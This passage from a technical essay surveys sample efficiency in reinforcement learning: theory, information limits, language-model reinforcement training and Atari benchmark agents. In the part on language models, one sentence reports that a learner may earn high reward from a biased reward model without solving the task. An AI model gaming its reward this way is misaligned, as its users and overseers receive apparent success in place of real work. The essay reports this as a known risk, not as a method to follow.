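Many standard agents explore by occasionally making a random move and otherwise playing the move that looks best. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) explains why this fails for Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimated value for each action in each position. The estimates all start at zero, and every reward is zero until the agent opens the lock by chance. Until then, updates don't change the estimates, so the agent chooses at random. The paper also proves that Q-learning becomes efficient when the agent adds a bonus to the value of actions it has rarely tried, much like the term U in AlphaGo Zero's search.

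The lock resembles a real game most closely when a beginner faces a strong opponent. A Go program that plays randomly would lose practically every game against a professional, and it could not learn from those losses which of its moves were better than others. Self-play removes this difficulty at the start, because when two random players meet, one of them wins, so the results are informative from the first game.

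Self-play does not help when both players lack a skill that is rewarded only after many correct steps, which is one reason AlphaStar started from human games. Single-player video games have no opponent to set the difficulty. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested their agent on 47 Atari games, excluding ones such as Montezuma's Revenge that usually need specialised exploration. Its average score is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on games that give reward only after many correct steps.

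### Generalisation is not enough

A network that generalises well might remove both costs. Theorists test this idea on a simpler function, which predicts the value of an action in a position as a weighted sum of d numbers, called features, that describe that position and action. The last layer of a network does much the same with features that the earlier layers compute.

In 2019, Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang proved that a good representation is not sufficient for sample-efficient reinforcement learning. Even if some weighted sum of the features matches the true value of every action to within a small error, a learner may need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the length of the game. Their hard case is a tree in which each move doubles the number of possible paths and only one final position has a reward.

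The proof treats a list of d numbers as a direction in space and relies on the fact that the number of directions nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with d. By the standard bound, about 28,000 features are enough to give each of 2⁵⁰ final positions its own direction, with overlaps of at most 0.1. One setting of the weights then describes the values in the whole tree to within 0.1. But visiting one final position reveals almost nothing about the others, so the learner has no efficient way to find those weights.

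In 2021, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári removed the small error, so that the weighted sum matched the best achievable values exactly, and gave the learner a simulator. The number of samples needed still grew exponentially in either d or the length of the game, whichever gave the smaller number. Their problems had enormous numbers of actions, but a 2022 follow-up found exponential growth with far fewer.

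The cost becomes polynomial, meaning that it grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, under stronger conditions:

- The table is small, and the agent directs its exploration.
- The features also describe how the game moves from one position to the next. Jin, Yang, Wang and Jordan proved in 2020 that the cost then depends on d and the length of the game, however many positions there are.
- The game has no chance element, and a weighted sum matches the best achievable values exactly. Wen and Van Roy proved in 2013 that an agent can then make do with about d episodes of less than perfect play.

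Go has no chance element, so it satisfies the first half of the last condition. It is unknown whether any network of practical size satisfies the second half. In the tree of Du and colleagues, which also has no chance element, a small error is enough to lose the guarantee.

Limiting the agent's choice of policies can also reduce the number of samples it needs. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a lower bound of C/ε² (times a logarithm) for any set of policies, where C is the number of distinct position-action pairs those policies can reach at the same stage of the worst possible game. The proof sets every reward in that game to zero except at this stage, so finding a good policy becomes a search among C slot machines with unknown payouts, and generalisation doesn't reduce the number of samples needed.

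### One bit per game

A different argument, from information theory, sets a limit on how much a learner can get out of its results. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent wins with probability p, the result of a game carries, on average,

−p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 at p = 0.1 and 0.08 at p = 0.01. Self-play keeps p near one half, where a result carries the most.

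A recorded expert move can provide much more information than the result of a game. If the network gave the expert's move a probability of q, seeing the move provides −log₂ q bits. An untrained network spreads its probability over 362 moves, so the first labels provide about 8.5 bits each. At that rate, Lee's 90 moves in Game 4 would provide about 765 bits, compared with one bit from the game's result. The gap narrows as the network improves, since a move it already predicts with a probability of one half provides only one bit. Some of the information reflects Lee's taste, because he often chose among several equally good moves.

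The bound looks severe for programs that learned from scratch. The results of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games contain at most 4.9 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes, while the 40 convolutional layers of its network had nearly 24 million weights. OLIVAW played about 50,000 games of Othello, each of which could end in a win, a loss or a draw, so the results contained at most 10 kilobytes, about as much as a few pages of text. If the results had been its only source of knowledge, all of its skill would have had to fit into those 10 kilobytes.

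The rest came from search. The rules of Othello or Go determine the best move in every position, so a learner that knows the rules and has unlimited computing power could work out perfect play without playing a game. In that sense, the sample complexity of Go is zero. Self-play and search add no outside information, but both do some of that computation. The one-bit limit applies to learners that receive only game results, so it doesn't limit what a learner can compute from the rules.

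*Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with a robotics researcher who rebuilt the program, explains why search probabilities are such useful training labels. They show how the alternative moves compare, which the chosen move alone would not. They are also useful from the start of training, so the agent can learn without waiting for a rare success. If the search returned exactly the network's own probabilities, the network would have nothing left to learn from it.

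The search depends on the value network, though, which still learns from one result per game. KataGo added targets for final ownership and score, which give the network more information from each game than the winner alone.

### Which move won the game

Even a full bit is hard to use because the result doesn't show which moves caused it (the credit assignment problem). The standard policy-gradient method multiplies the reward by a *score* for each move, which is the direction to change the weights to make that move more likely. The method therefore raises the probability of every move the agent made after a win and lowers it after a loss.

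Suppose that an agent makes 200 choices in a game, each between two equally probable moves, and has a separate weight for each choice. Only one choice matters. The right move there wins 55 per cent of games and the wrong one 45. The reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and each score is +½ or −½. The average product of reward and score is then 0.05 for the choice that matters and 0 for the other 199. In any one game, every product is +½ or −½, so all 200 weights receive noise ten times as large as the signal for the one choice that matters.

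After 400 games, the average for the decisive choice is about 0.05, twice its standard error of 0.025. About nine of the other 199 choices will by chance have an average at least as far from zero. After 1,600 games the standard error is half as large, and in most runs no irrelevant choice will have an average as far from zero as the decisive one.

The number of games needed depends on the set-up. If a win counts 1 and a loss 0, the agent needs about 800 games for the estimated effect of the decisive choice to reach twice its standard error. Subtracting the average reward, 0.5, from each result brings the number back to 400. The subtracted value, called a *baseline*, reduces the noise without changing what the agent learns on average. If all 200 choices adjust the same weight, their noise adds up, and the number of games rises to about 80,000.

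*AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) splits the variance of the total into one variance term for each of the T moves and one covariance term for each of the T(T − 1)/2 pairs of moves. A game of 200 moves has 19,900 pairs. If the moves' contributions are independent, the covariance terms are zero and the total variance grows in proportion to T. If the contributions tend to push in the same direction, it can grow with T². The second case is closer to practice because networks share weights among all their moves.

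The note corrects Jang's statement in the interview that treating each move as a separate action increases the variance. When the only reward comes at the end, treating moves separately or together gives exactly the same estimate. When there are rewards along the way, treating them separately gives a less noisy estimate because it does not credit a move with rewards that came before it.

Accurate values would almost remove the problem. In the example, the value would stay at 0 until the decisive choice, move to +0.1 or −0.1, and stay there until the result, so a single game would show which move mattered. Ataraxos filters its training moves using advantages, which are estimates of this change. The learner still has to estimate values from noisy results, but each result informs its estimates for every similar position.

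In an example closer to real play, Jang considers two nearly identical Go policies that play 100 games of 300 moves, with one winning 51–49 because of a single better move. Training on the winner's moves would mix that move with up to 30,000 others that teach the policy nothing new. The score would also be too close to show that the winner was better, because chance alone shifts the number of wins in 100 even games by about five. Tree search avoids both problems by comparing alternatives from the same position.

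### Targets that move

In reinforcement learning, the agent's own behaviour determines the targets, so they change as it learns, whereas in imitation learning the label for a position stays the same throughout training.

A position may be winning only if the agent finds a difficult reply later on. Early in training the agent misses the reply, and the position is worth perhaps −0.4. After it learns the reply, the position is worth +0.4, so the results stored for that position from earlier games are misleading. AlphaGo Zero reduced this problem by training only on the latest 500,000 games, about a tenth of the games in its short run. A shorter window would give more recent results but fewer of them.

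Temporal-difference learning adds another problem because it moves one estimate towards another. A network gives similar values to similar positions, so raising the value of one position tends to raise the value of the next, which is the target. The estimates can keep rising this way for a long time without any new reward. A common remedy is to take the targets from a second copy of the network that changes more slowly. Pan and Schölkopf do this with a moving average of the weights.

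They also try to learn something steadier than values. When an agent improves, the values of a position and most of its moves rise, while the differences between the moves change less. Their agent learns these differences, called advantages, directly. It matched Rainbow, a well-known Atari agent, with 20 million frames instead of 200 million. Steadier targets are only one possible reason, since the new agent also had a deeper network and a memory. It needed a network eight times as wide to match a version of Rainbow with the deeper network.

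Jang tried refreshing the targets by searching positions from old games again with the current network, so that the targets reflected its present strength. This made training more stable and kept the GPU busy, but it also used some of the network's capacity on positions the program would no longer reach. He left the method out of the published code because he considered it too complex.

The data also change as the agent learns. An agent that gives up an opening stops producing games with it, so it has little chance of finding out if that was a mistake. Opponents change as well, which is why AlphaStar's designers kept a league of old players. All of these effects make earlier experience less useful, which is one reason an agent needs so many more games than it would, in principle, need to estimate a fixed quantity.

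### The argument over language models

The one-bit argument became a public dispute in 2025, when AI companies were using much more of their computing to train language models by reinforcement. In this training, a model writes a long answer and a program checks whether it is correct. The model has usually already learned to predict text in pre-training, where every word or word fragment (a *token*) is a label.

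*LoRA Without Regret*, a report by the AI company Thinking Machines, uses this argument to explain experiments in which researchers trained a small add-on to a model, called an adapter, and left the model's own weights fixed. On mathematics problems, training the smallest adapter worked as well as training all the weights. The researchers had predicted this because each answer's reward carries at most one bit of information. In one experiment, 10,000 problems with 32 answers each gave at most 320,000 bits, while the adapter had about 3 million parameters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million answers, which gave at most 5.3 million bits.

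The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a token provides up to 16 bits of information early in pre-training and about 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning, a 10,000-token answer graded pass or fail provides at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token, and a million-token task provides at most a hundredth of that per token. Overall, the essay estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pre-training.

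Patel had made a related point, which he repeated in his interview with Jang. An untrained model has about one chance in 100,000 of completing "The sky is" with "blue". Telling it the answer provides 16.6 bits of information. If it guesses and is told only whether it was right, it gets about 0.0002 bits on average, because the guess is nearly always wrong. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) similarly concludes that when a policy succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, reliably estimating a single component of the policy gradient can take about 10,000 attempts.

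The arithmetic is correct, but it gives only an upper limit. According to the Oxford essay, a model may not absorb all the available information, scoring partial success could provide more than one bit, and many of the bits in internet text are of little use. The essay suggests that reinforcement learning succeeds by teaching narrow skills in great depth, while adding little breadth.

The July 2026 blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* notes that reinforcement learning often produces large gains in as few as ten training steps. At DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 512 answers a step, ten steps would supply at most about 5,000 bits. The post argues that these few bits are enough because they all concern success at the task, whereas most of the information in text concerns incidental word choices, which act as noise.

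As evidence, the post says that policy gradients outperform ordinary training on a model's own successful answers, even though the latter has a label for every token. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the model wrote those answers, so the only outside information is still that they were correct. The number of labeled tokens therefore doesn't measure how much the model can learn from them. The post is explicitly speculative and reports no experiments.

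The post's account of when the method fails is more convincing, and it agrees with Patel's. A few bits are enough if the model is already close to the desired behaviour, as it can be after pre-training, but far too few if it has to learn everything from reward. The post counts the Atari agents and AlphaZero among the models that learn everything from reward. That describes the Atari agents better than AlphaZero, which also had a target from search to learn from at every move.

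*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (Gernitis), a student project at Stanford, tested the bit count's prediction that richer rewards should need larger adapters if the information in the reward determines how large an adapter has to be. The project trained a small model on mathematics problems with a reward for the final answer, for each step of the reasoning, or for every token. The smallest adapter was sufficient in all three cases. It may have had room to spare even for the richest reward, so the result counts against using adapter size as a measure of information more than against the one-bit limit.

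Other researchers accept the limit and try to give the learner more information from each attempt. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* notes that a research agent's run of 5 to 30 minutes produces detailed logs, which standard training reduces to one number, and argues for giving the learner written feedback instead. Rewarding each step of the reasoning also provides more information, but those rewards usually have to come from a trained model. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that these models can be biased, and that the learner may find ways to earn a high reward without solving the task. Checking the final answer gives a cruder signal but is harder to cheat.

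### Ordinary games

None of the lower bounds is about Go, chess or StarCraft. A worst-case lower bound shows that a class of problems contains at least one that is hard for every learner, and the proofs construct that problem as a combination lock or a tree with a single reward. Upper bounds hold for every problem in the class, so they are far too high for an easy one. This is how AlphaGo Zero could learn Go in about 10¹⁷² times fewer steps than the table formula gives.

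Popular games have features that make learning easier. Similar positions mostly have similar values, players of equal strength each win about half of their games, and a slight improvement in play usually wins slightly more games right away. No theorem shows how much these features reduce the number of games needed to learn Go. Chen and colleagues write that sharp and complete results still exist only in relatively basic settings, and their book deals mainly with problems small enough to fit in a table. Theory therefore cannot establish whether AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games were close to the minimum for a program of its kind.

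Some researchers have begun to measure individual games instead of classes. In a 2023 paper on what they call the effective horizon, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan calculated exact values for 155 small games and tasks without chance elements, most of them cut down from popular benchmarks. Deep reinforcement learning tended to succeed where the move that does best when all later moves are random is also the best move under perfect play, and to fail where the two differed. Nobody can run this test on full-sized Go, because it requires knowing the best moves. But the Go programs before AlphaGo judged positions largely by finishing the game many times with more or less random moves, and reached strong amateur level, so random continuations evidently contain a good deal of information about which moves are good.

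## Tests with a fixed amount of experience

No theorem gives the number of games a learner needs for Go or any other popular game. Experimenters instead fix the amount of play, let different agents learn from that much, and compare their scores. The most common such test is Atari 100k, which Kaiser and colleagues introduced in 2020. For each of 26 Atari games, an agent starts from random weights and has 100,000 environment steps to learn. At four frames a step, that is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play at normal speed. The input is usually the last four frames in grey, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, as in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026).

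Two hours is also roughly how long a professional games tester practised before setting the human reference scores, according to *Bigger, Better, Faster*.

### Scoring 26 games at once

Points in one game are not comparable with points in another, so researchers convert them:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

"Random" is the average score of a program that chooses its actions at random, and "human" is the tester's score. A result of 0 means a score equal to random play, and 1, or 100 per cent, means a score equal to the tester's.

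*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) lists the scores of BBF, a strong agent from 2023. In Breakout, where the player breaks bricks with a ball, random play earned 0.9 points, the human tester 30 and BBF 341.6. BBF's normalised score is therefore (341.6 − 0.9) / (30 − 0.9) = 11.7. In Alien, random play earned 184.8 points, the tester 7,128 and BBF 1,092.4, so BBF's normalised score is 0.13.

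The reference scores vary between papers. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives 1,027 points for random play in H.E.R.O., while Feigenbaum and colleagues give 224.6. Using the higher figure lowers BBF's score in that game from 22 to 20 per cent, so a gap of a point or two between papers may come from the references alone.

BBF beat the tester in nine of the 26 games. Whether that counts as human-level play depends on the choice of average. The mean score is 1.97, nearly double the tester's level, and Breakout alone contributes 0.45 of it. The median is 0.73, below the tester's level. It depends only on the two middle-ranked games, so doubling BBF's score in Alien or halving it in Breakout would not change it.

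The *interquartile mean* is a compromise. Researchers pool the scores of all training runs on all games, discard the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and average the rest. BBF's interquartile mean is 0.84. A few very high scores can't inflate this average, but it also leaves out complete failures. In the game Private Eye, BBF earned 33 points against the tester's 69,571, and this result falls in the discarded quarter. The *optimality gap*, the average amount by which scores fall short of 1, includes such failures. Many recent papers, such as *From Observations to Events* (2026), report all four numbers.

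### Learning a model of the game

Kaiser and colleagues' own method, SimPLe, learned to predict the game's next frames and practised on its predictions. Its median score was 14.4 per cent. Two groups then showed that an existing agent, Rainbow, could do about as well without predicting frames when tuned for the small budget. One of the retuned versions made four times as many network updates per step as the original. After this, some researchers doubted that learning a model of the game helped at all.

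*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) revived the idea with the agent EfficientZero. Its mean human-normalised score was 194.3 per cent and its median 109.0 per cent, about 2.8 and 2.6 times the previous best. It was the first agent to beat the human tester on both averages with two hours of play per game.

EfficientZero builds on MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans by tree search as AlphaGo Zero does, but without being given the rules of the game. One network turns the recent frames into a list of numbers, the *latent state*. Another predicts the next latent state and the reward from a latent state and an action. The search runs entirely on these predictions, without running the game. MuZero trains both networks only on rewards, search results and value estimates. Two hours of play provide too little of this data to train an accurate model, because each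 reward is a single number and often zero.

Ye and colleagues made three changes. First, they trained the predicted states directly. After each action, the first network turns the real next frame into a latent state, which becomes the target for the prediction. This target contains at least a few hundred numbers and is available at every step, whether or not the agent scores. The training also covers predictions several steps ahead.

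The second change is that EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next several steps, which is all the search needs. MuZero has to predict the reward of each step, and the errors add up along a line of search. The exact timing of a reward can be hard to predict. In Pong, a simple tennis game, anyone can see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but few could name the frame in which the point will be lost.

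The third change deals with old experience. To estimate the value of a stored position, MuZero adds the rewards that followed it to the estimated value of the position reached. But a weaker version of the agent earned those rewards, and the current version might have done better. EfficientZero corrects for this by using its learned model and current policy to estimate what would follow.

Ye and colleagues compare EfficientZero with DQN after 200 million frames, which is 500 times as much play. DQN had a mean of 220 per cent and a median of 96 per cent, so it did better than EfficientZero on the mean and worse on the median.

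EfficientZero trains for about 8.5 hours on four GPUs and 512 CPU cores, according to *Bigger, Better, Faster*. That is about 34 GPU-hours for 111 minutes of play.

### More updates, and resets to survive them

An agent without a model can also learn more from the same play by training on its stored experience more often, at a higher replay ratio (updates per step). Over 100,000 steps, DQN's ratio of 0.25 gives 25,000 updates, while a ratio of 16 gives 1.6 million.

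For years, high replay ratios made agents worse. The network trains repeatedly on the little experience it has early on, fits it too closely, and then learns poorly from later experience. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, by D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues, describes each update as reducing the network's ability to learn. At a high ratio, the network loses this ability before the agent has collected enough data.

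Their remedy is to replace part of the network with random weights at regular intervals. The agent keeps its stored experience, so the refreshed network can relearn from everything collected so far instead of building on what it learned in the first few minutes. The more updates an agent makes per step, the more often it needs a reset. With resets, D'Oro and colleagues trained with about ten times as many updates as usual and considerably improved scores on Atari 100k and on simulated robots.

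The Atari version, SR-SPR, resets the last layers of its network completely, but moves each weight in the earlier, image-processing layers only 20 per cent of the way towards a random value, so these layers keep most of what they have learned about the pictures. SR-SPR also trains its network to predict its own future internal states, much as EfficientZero does, but doesn't use the predictions to plan. At a replay ratio of 16, a run uses a quarter of an Nvidia A100 GPU for a day, or about 6 GPU-hours.

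### Larger networks

When reinforcement learning agents had little experience to train on, bigger networks usually did worse, although in much of machine learning a bigger network trained on the same data does better. When the BBF team widened SR-SPR's network, performance peaked at one to two times the standard width and then collapsed.

*Bigger, Better, Faster* describes the changes that let BBF use a network of 15 layers, each four times the standard width. DQN's network had five layers.

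- BBF resets harder, moving the image-processing weights 50 per cent of the way to random values. It does this every 40,000 updates, which at a replay ratio of 8 means every 5,000 steps, or about 20 times in a run.
- *Weight decay* shrinks all the weights slightly at every update, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its small stock of experience. It helped more at higher replay ratios.
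- After each reset, the agent first learns from rewards over ten steps and gradually shortens this to three. Long stretches pass information back quickly, while short ones depend less on the choices of older policies and give more accurate values in the end.
- Over the same period, the discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997, which stretches the agent's horizon from about 33 steps to about 330.

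BBF also takes its learning targets from a slowly changing copy of the network, which earlier agents on this benchmark often left out. The copy was essential with a large network. The team removed random noise in the weights, a common aid to exploration, because it did not help and made each evaluation take 2.5 times as much computation.

At a replay ratio of 8, BBF's interquartile mean was above 1.0, about twice SR-SPR's and close to EfficientZero's. A run used half an A100 for ten hours, or 5 GPU-hours. IRIS, another 2023 agent that trains inside a learned model, took 84 GPU-hours and scored lower.

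### After BBF

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended EfficientZero to robot control, where an action is a set of continuous quantities and a search cannot try every option. Its search samples some actions from the current policy and others from a flatter distribution that includes unlikely ones, then uses simulations to narrow the sample down to the best. The agent also estimates the values of old positions entirely from search with the current model. EfficientZero V2 beat DreamerV3, a widely used agent that learns inside a model of its environment, on 50 of 66 tasks across Atari and simulated robots.

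In 2026 Feigenbaum and colleagues combined five complete BBF agents into one. Each of the five stores its own experience and trains on its own samples from it. The combined agent chooses actions and calculates learning targets from the average of the five value estimates. Averaging cancels part of the random error, which is large when data are scarce. But each network's targets need estimates from all five networks, so every round of updates takes 25 target calculations, compared with one for BBF.

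Feigenbaum and colleagues ran everything at a replay ratio of 2 because they lacked the computing resources for 8. BBF scored an interquartile mean of 0.84, the ensemble 0.96, and a single BBF network widened to about the same total size only 0.72. The gain over BBF looks smaller on the other averages. The scores listed for each game give the ensemble a mean of 2.00 against BBF's 1.97, and a median of 0.76 against 0.73. The ensemble gained mostly in games with middling scores, such as Up'n Down, where it went from 0.67 to 1.80. In Breakout it lost nearly half of BBF's very high score, which the interquartile mean excludes.

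Other recent gains need no extra computing. Most agents explore by occasionally taking a random action. In *Counteractive RL* (Korkmaz, 2025), the agent instead takes the action that its network rates lowest. Early in training the ratings are close to random, so this action earns about as much as any other. But its result tends to differ more from the network's estimate, which gives the network more to learn. Korkmaz reports a 248 per cent improvement over the baseline agent on Atari 100k. The experiment does not show whether the method would help an agent as strong as BBF.

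*V-Simba* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a network for simulated robots that learn from camera images. The network has added normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside it in a stable range, and it shrinks the images early to save computation. It learned from fewer samples than the standard network, although it had only 5.0 million weights compared with 7.2 million. A million training steps took 4.8 hours, down from 5.4.

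### What experience costs in computation

The table covers a run on one game. The GPU-hours for the first four rows come from the BBF team's figures. The last two rows are based on Feigenbaum and colleagues' finding that the ensemble took 8.11 times as long as BBF and the widened network took 14.03 times as long.

| Agent | Interquartile mean | Updates in 100,000 steps | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
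| EfficientZero | close to BBF at ratio 8 | 120,000, with batches 8 times as large | 34, plus 512 CPU cores |
| SR-SPR, replay ratio 16 | about half of BBF at ratio 8 | 1.6 million | 6 |
| BBF, replay ratio 8 | above 1.0 | 800,000 | 5 |
| BBF, replay ratio 2 | 0.84 | 200,000 | 1.25 |
| Five BBF networks, ratio 2 | 0.96 | 1 million | about 10 |
| BBF widened fivefold, ratio 2 | 0.72 | 200,000 | about 18 |

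Running four times as many updates raised BBF's score from 0.84 to above 1.0 and took four times the GPU time. Using an ensemble of five networks raised the score less and took twice as much GPU time as the run with more updates. When experience is scarce and computing is limited, it is better to raise the replay ratio before adding networks, at least up to a ratio of 8. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect the ensemble to improve at a higher ratio too, but nobody has spent the GPU time to test this.

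In two of the BBF team's experiments on 55 games, BBF roughly matched DQN's final level with different amounts of play. At a ratio of 8 updates per step, it did so after 100,000 steps, which took 800,000 updates and about 5 GPU-hours. At a ratio of 2, it did so before 200,000 steps, which took at most 400,000 updates and 2.5 GPU-hours. The higher ratio therefore saved at most 111 minutes of play and used at least 2.5 more GPU-hours, or about 1.35 for every hour of play saved.

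Using more computation to save experience is not worthwhile with a simulator that runs a thousand steps a second, because 100,000 extra steps take less than two minutes. For a robot that practises in real time and needs a person to watch it, an hour of practice may well cost more than an hour and a half on a GPU.

### Agents with no limit on frames

Other researchers asked how many frames an agent needs to beat the human tester in each of 57 Atari games. Agent57, which DeepMind presented in 2020, was the first to do so. Its slowest game took 78 billion frames, which is 41 years of continuous play and about 195,000 times the Atari 100k budget.

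The last few games, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, resemble the combination lock, and an agent that plays at random almost never scores in them. Agent57 therefore learns 32 policies at once. Each maximises the game's reward plus a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and the size of the bonus and the discount factor vary between policies. A controller chooses which policy plays next based on how well each has been scoring, so the agent can explore early and concentrate on points later.

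Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, reached the same goal in 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. Their agent, MEME, trains all 32 policies on every stored step, while Agent57 trained only the policy that had played it. MEME also takes its learning targets from the current network instead of the older copy Agent57 used, so its value estimates reflect a rare reward sooner. This can make the estimates diverge, so MEME skips an update when its current estimate is far from the older copy's and the update would push it further. Removing this arrangement hurt performance more than removing any other component.

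MEME needed fewer frames than Agent57 in every game, from 9 times fewer in Road Runner to 721 times fewer in Skiing, with a median of 35. The 200-fold figure in the title compares the totals for beating the tester in all 57 games, which depend on the slowest game.

The mean is also a weak measure when play is unlimited. MuZero had a mean score of 4,998 per cent after 20 billion frames but beat the tester in only 51 of the 57 games. MEME had a lower mean, 4,087 per cent after one billion frames, but beat the tester in all 57.

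Kapturowski and colleagues argue that a budget of 100,000 steps pushes researchers towards games where exploration is easy. Private Eye, where BBF scored almost nothing, was also among the last games in which MEME passed the tester's score. A higher replay ratio can't help much there, because an agent that has never found a reward has none in its stored experience to learn from. Atari 100k therefore mostly tests how quickly an agent learns from frequent points, while reaching the 57-game target depends on finding rare ones.

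### Objections and replies

In *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, Korkmaz (2026) criticizes researchers' assumption that a method that performs best with abundant data will also perform best with little. Many papers on Atari 100k compared their agents with versions of Rainbow, which was designed for 200 million frames. Korkmaz trained seven older agents with both amounts of data. The best median score at 100,000 steps was 0.23, from *dueling*, a simple 2016 design that estimates the value of a position separately from the advantage of each action. Three later agents that predict the whole range of possible future scores, rather than just the average, had medians between 0.05 and 0.09. Such predictions need more data to become accurate.

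Korkmaz also gives a theoretical argument for a learner that predicts values as a weighted sum of d features. Its *regret*, the total reward lost compared with the best possible policy, grows roughly as

d·√K + √d·I·K

K is the number of episodes played, and I measures how badly the features fit the game even with unlimited data. Suppose a small model has d = 25 and I = 0.02, and a large one has d = 100 and I = 0.001. After 40,000 episodes, the small model's regret is 9,000 and the large model's is 20,400. After 4 million, the small model's is 450,000 and the large model's is 240,000. The small model learns its few weights quickly, but its poor fit adds a little regret in every episode.

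The theorem shows that such reversals can happen in a worst case, for a simpler kind of model than a neural network. They also happened in the experiment, though less clearly than the medians suggest, since dueling's mean score was 0.29, behind two rivals at 0.32 and 0.31. BBF complicates the idea that small models suit small budgets, because its large network, once regularised, did better than a small one.

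To test longer training, the BBF team trained three agents for a million steps at a replay ratio of 2. BBF stayed well ahead and by the end matched Rainbow's performance at 20 million steps, but SR-SPR's lead over its predecessor, SPR, faded before a million. A ranking at 100,000 steps is therefore good evidence for problems with about that much data, but weak evidence for problems with more.

Korkmaz's strongest example is the agent from *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, which trains on slightly altered copies of each image. The paper reported a gain of 82 per cent over a version of Rainbow. The agent was built on the dueling design, however, and Korkmaz found a gain of 11 per cent over plain dueling. A later re-implementation with a different number of random seeds did worse than plain dueling.

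Results also vary from run to run because the agents start from different random weights and explore differently. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports that SPR scored 180 points in Bank Heist over five runs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 34 to 432. Feigenbaum and colleagues' BBF averaged 5,344 points in Kangaroo, with a standard deviation of 2,952 across five runs. A comparison on one game with five runs per agent is often worthless. Pooling all the games helps, since five runs on each of 26 games give 130 results, and most papers now give confidence intervals for the pooled score. More runs would help further, but at a replay ratio of 8, the 15 runs per game that the BBF team used in its component tests take about 1,950 GPU-hours for each version of the agent.

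The choice of games may favour some methods. Korkmaz points out that the 26 games were ones in which either SimPLe or Rainbow did well, and researchers have been adjusting their agents to the same 26 ever since. The BBF team checked for this with 29 Atari games outside the benchmark. BBF scored markedly lower on them, but so did DQN, and BBF with 100,000 steps roughly matched DQN with 500 times as much data on both sets. The components of BBF generally mattered more on the new games. BBF's performance also held up when the game ignored the agent's choice a quarter of the time and repeated its previous action, which stops an agent from succeeding by memorising a fixed sequence. These checks are fairly convincing for BBF, but they do not cover other agents, many of which have scores only for the original 26 games without the random repeats.

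The human reference is one tester's score after two hours of practice, far below what good players achieve. Some studies use the best human scores instead, and *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reserves the word "superhuman" for agents that beat those. A result of 1 against an average-human score means only human-level play. The tester is still a reasonable comparison for learning speed, because tester and agent had about the same amount of practice. An agent that scores above 1 has learned more in two hours than the tester did, but it may still be far from the best human play.

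### A football game with slow samples

Atari games take so little computing to run that a limit of 100,000 steps is artificial, but in a commercial video game the limit can be real. In *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) trained a goalkeeper for EA SPORTS FC 25, a football game from Electronic Arts. On a standard development machine, the game produced only 120 samples a second, while modern research simulators produce thousands. Developers also change a game constantly, so an agent that takes a week to train may be out of date when training ends.

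The agent controls where the goalkeeper stands and how hard he moves. Its inputs are 110 numbers, such as the positions of the ball and nearby opponents, rather than images. The team began with SAC and added techniques from the Atari work. The replay ratio was 1, and every 100,000 steps they reset the agent's networks completely. Right after each reset, they paused the game and made thousands of updates on stored experience, so the new networks relearned the basics before playing again.

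Two further measures made better use of each sample. A goalkeeper has few interesting moments in a full match, so the team worked with a professional goalkeeper to build short scenarios and trained the agent on easy ones before difficult ones. The agent also learned from recordings of the game's existing hand-written goalkeeper. These recordings made up half of each training batch at the start of each phase, and the team dropped them after the phase's first reset so that the agent could surpass the hand-written goalkeeper.

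Training took 600,000 steps and 18 to 24 hours. Standard SAC needed four days to match the existing goalkeeper. When the team removed one component at a time, performance dropped most without the replay and reset scheme. The recordings mainly sped up early training.

In an automatic test of 2,000 shots, the new goalkeeper succeeded 73.5 per cent of the time and the old one 65.6. Sestini and colleagues regard this as the fairest test, because neither goalkeeper's development had used it. An experienced human player then played 400 short games against each. The new goalkeeper saved 54.1 per cent of shots and the old one 48.3. If each rate rests on about 400 shots, the gap is about 1.7 standard errors, so this test alone is not conclusive. The old goalkeeper still did slightly better on 344 situations that the designers had written with it in mind, succeeding in 94.0 per cent of them, compared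 with 91.5 per cent for the new one.

Fixing a weakness afterwards took another 200,000 steps and three to six hours. In one scenario that testers had flagged, retraining raised the success rate from 28 to 78 per cent. Two more rounds of retraining on other scenarios then lowered the rate in the first scenario to 69 per cent. Electronic Arts adopted the method for the next game in the series.

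## Playing strength as a function of compute

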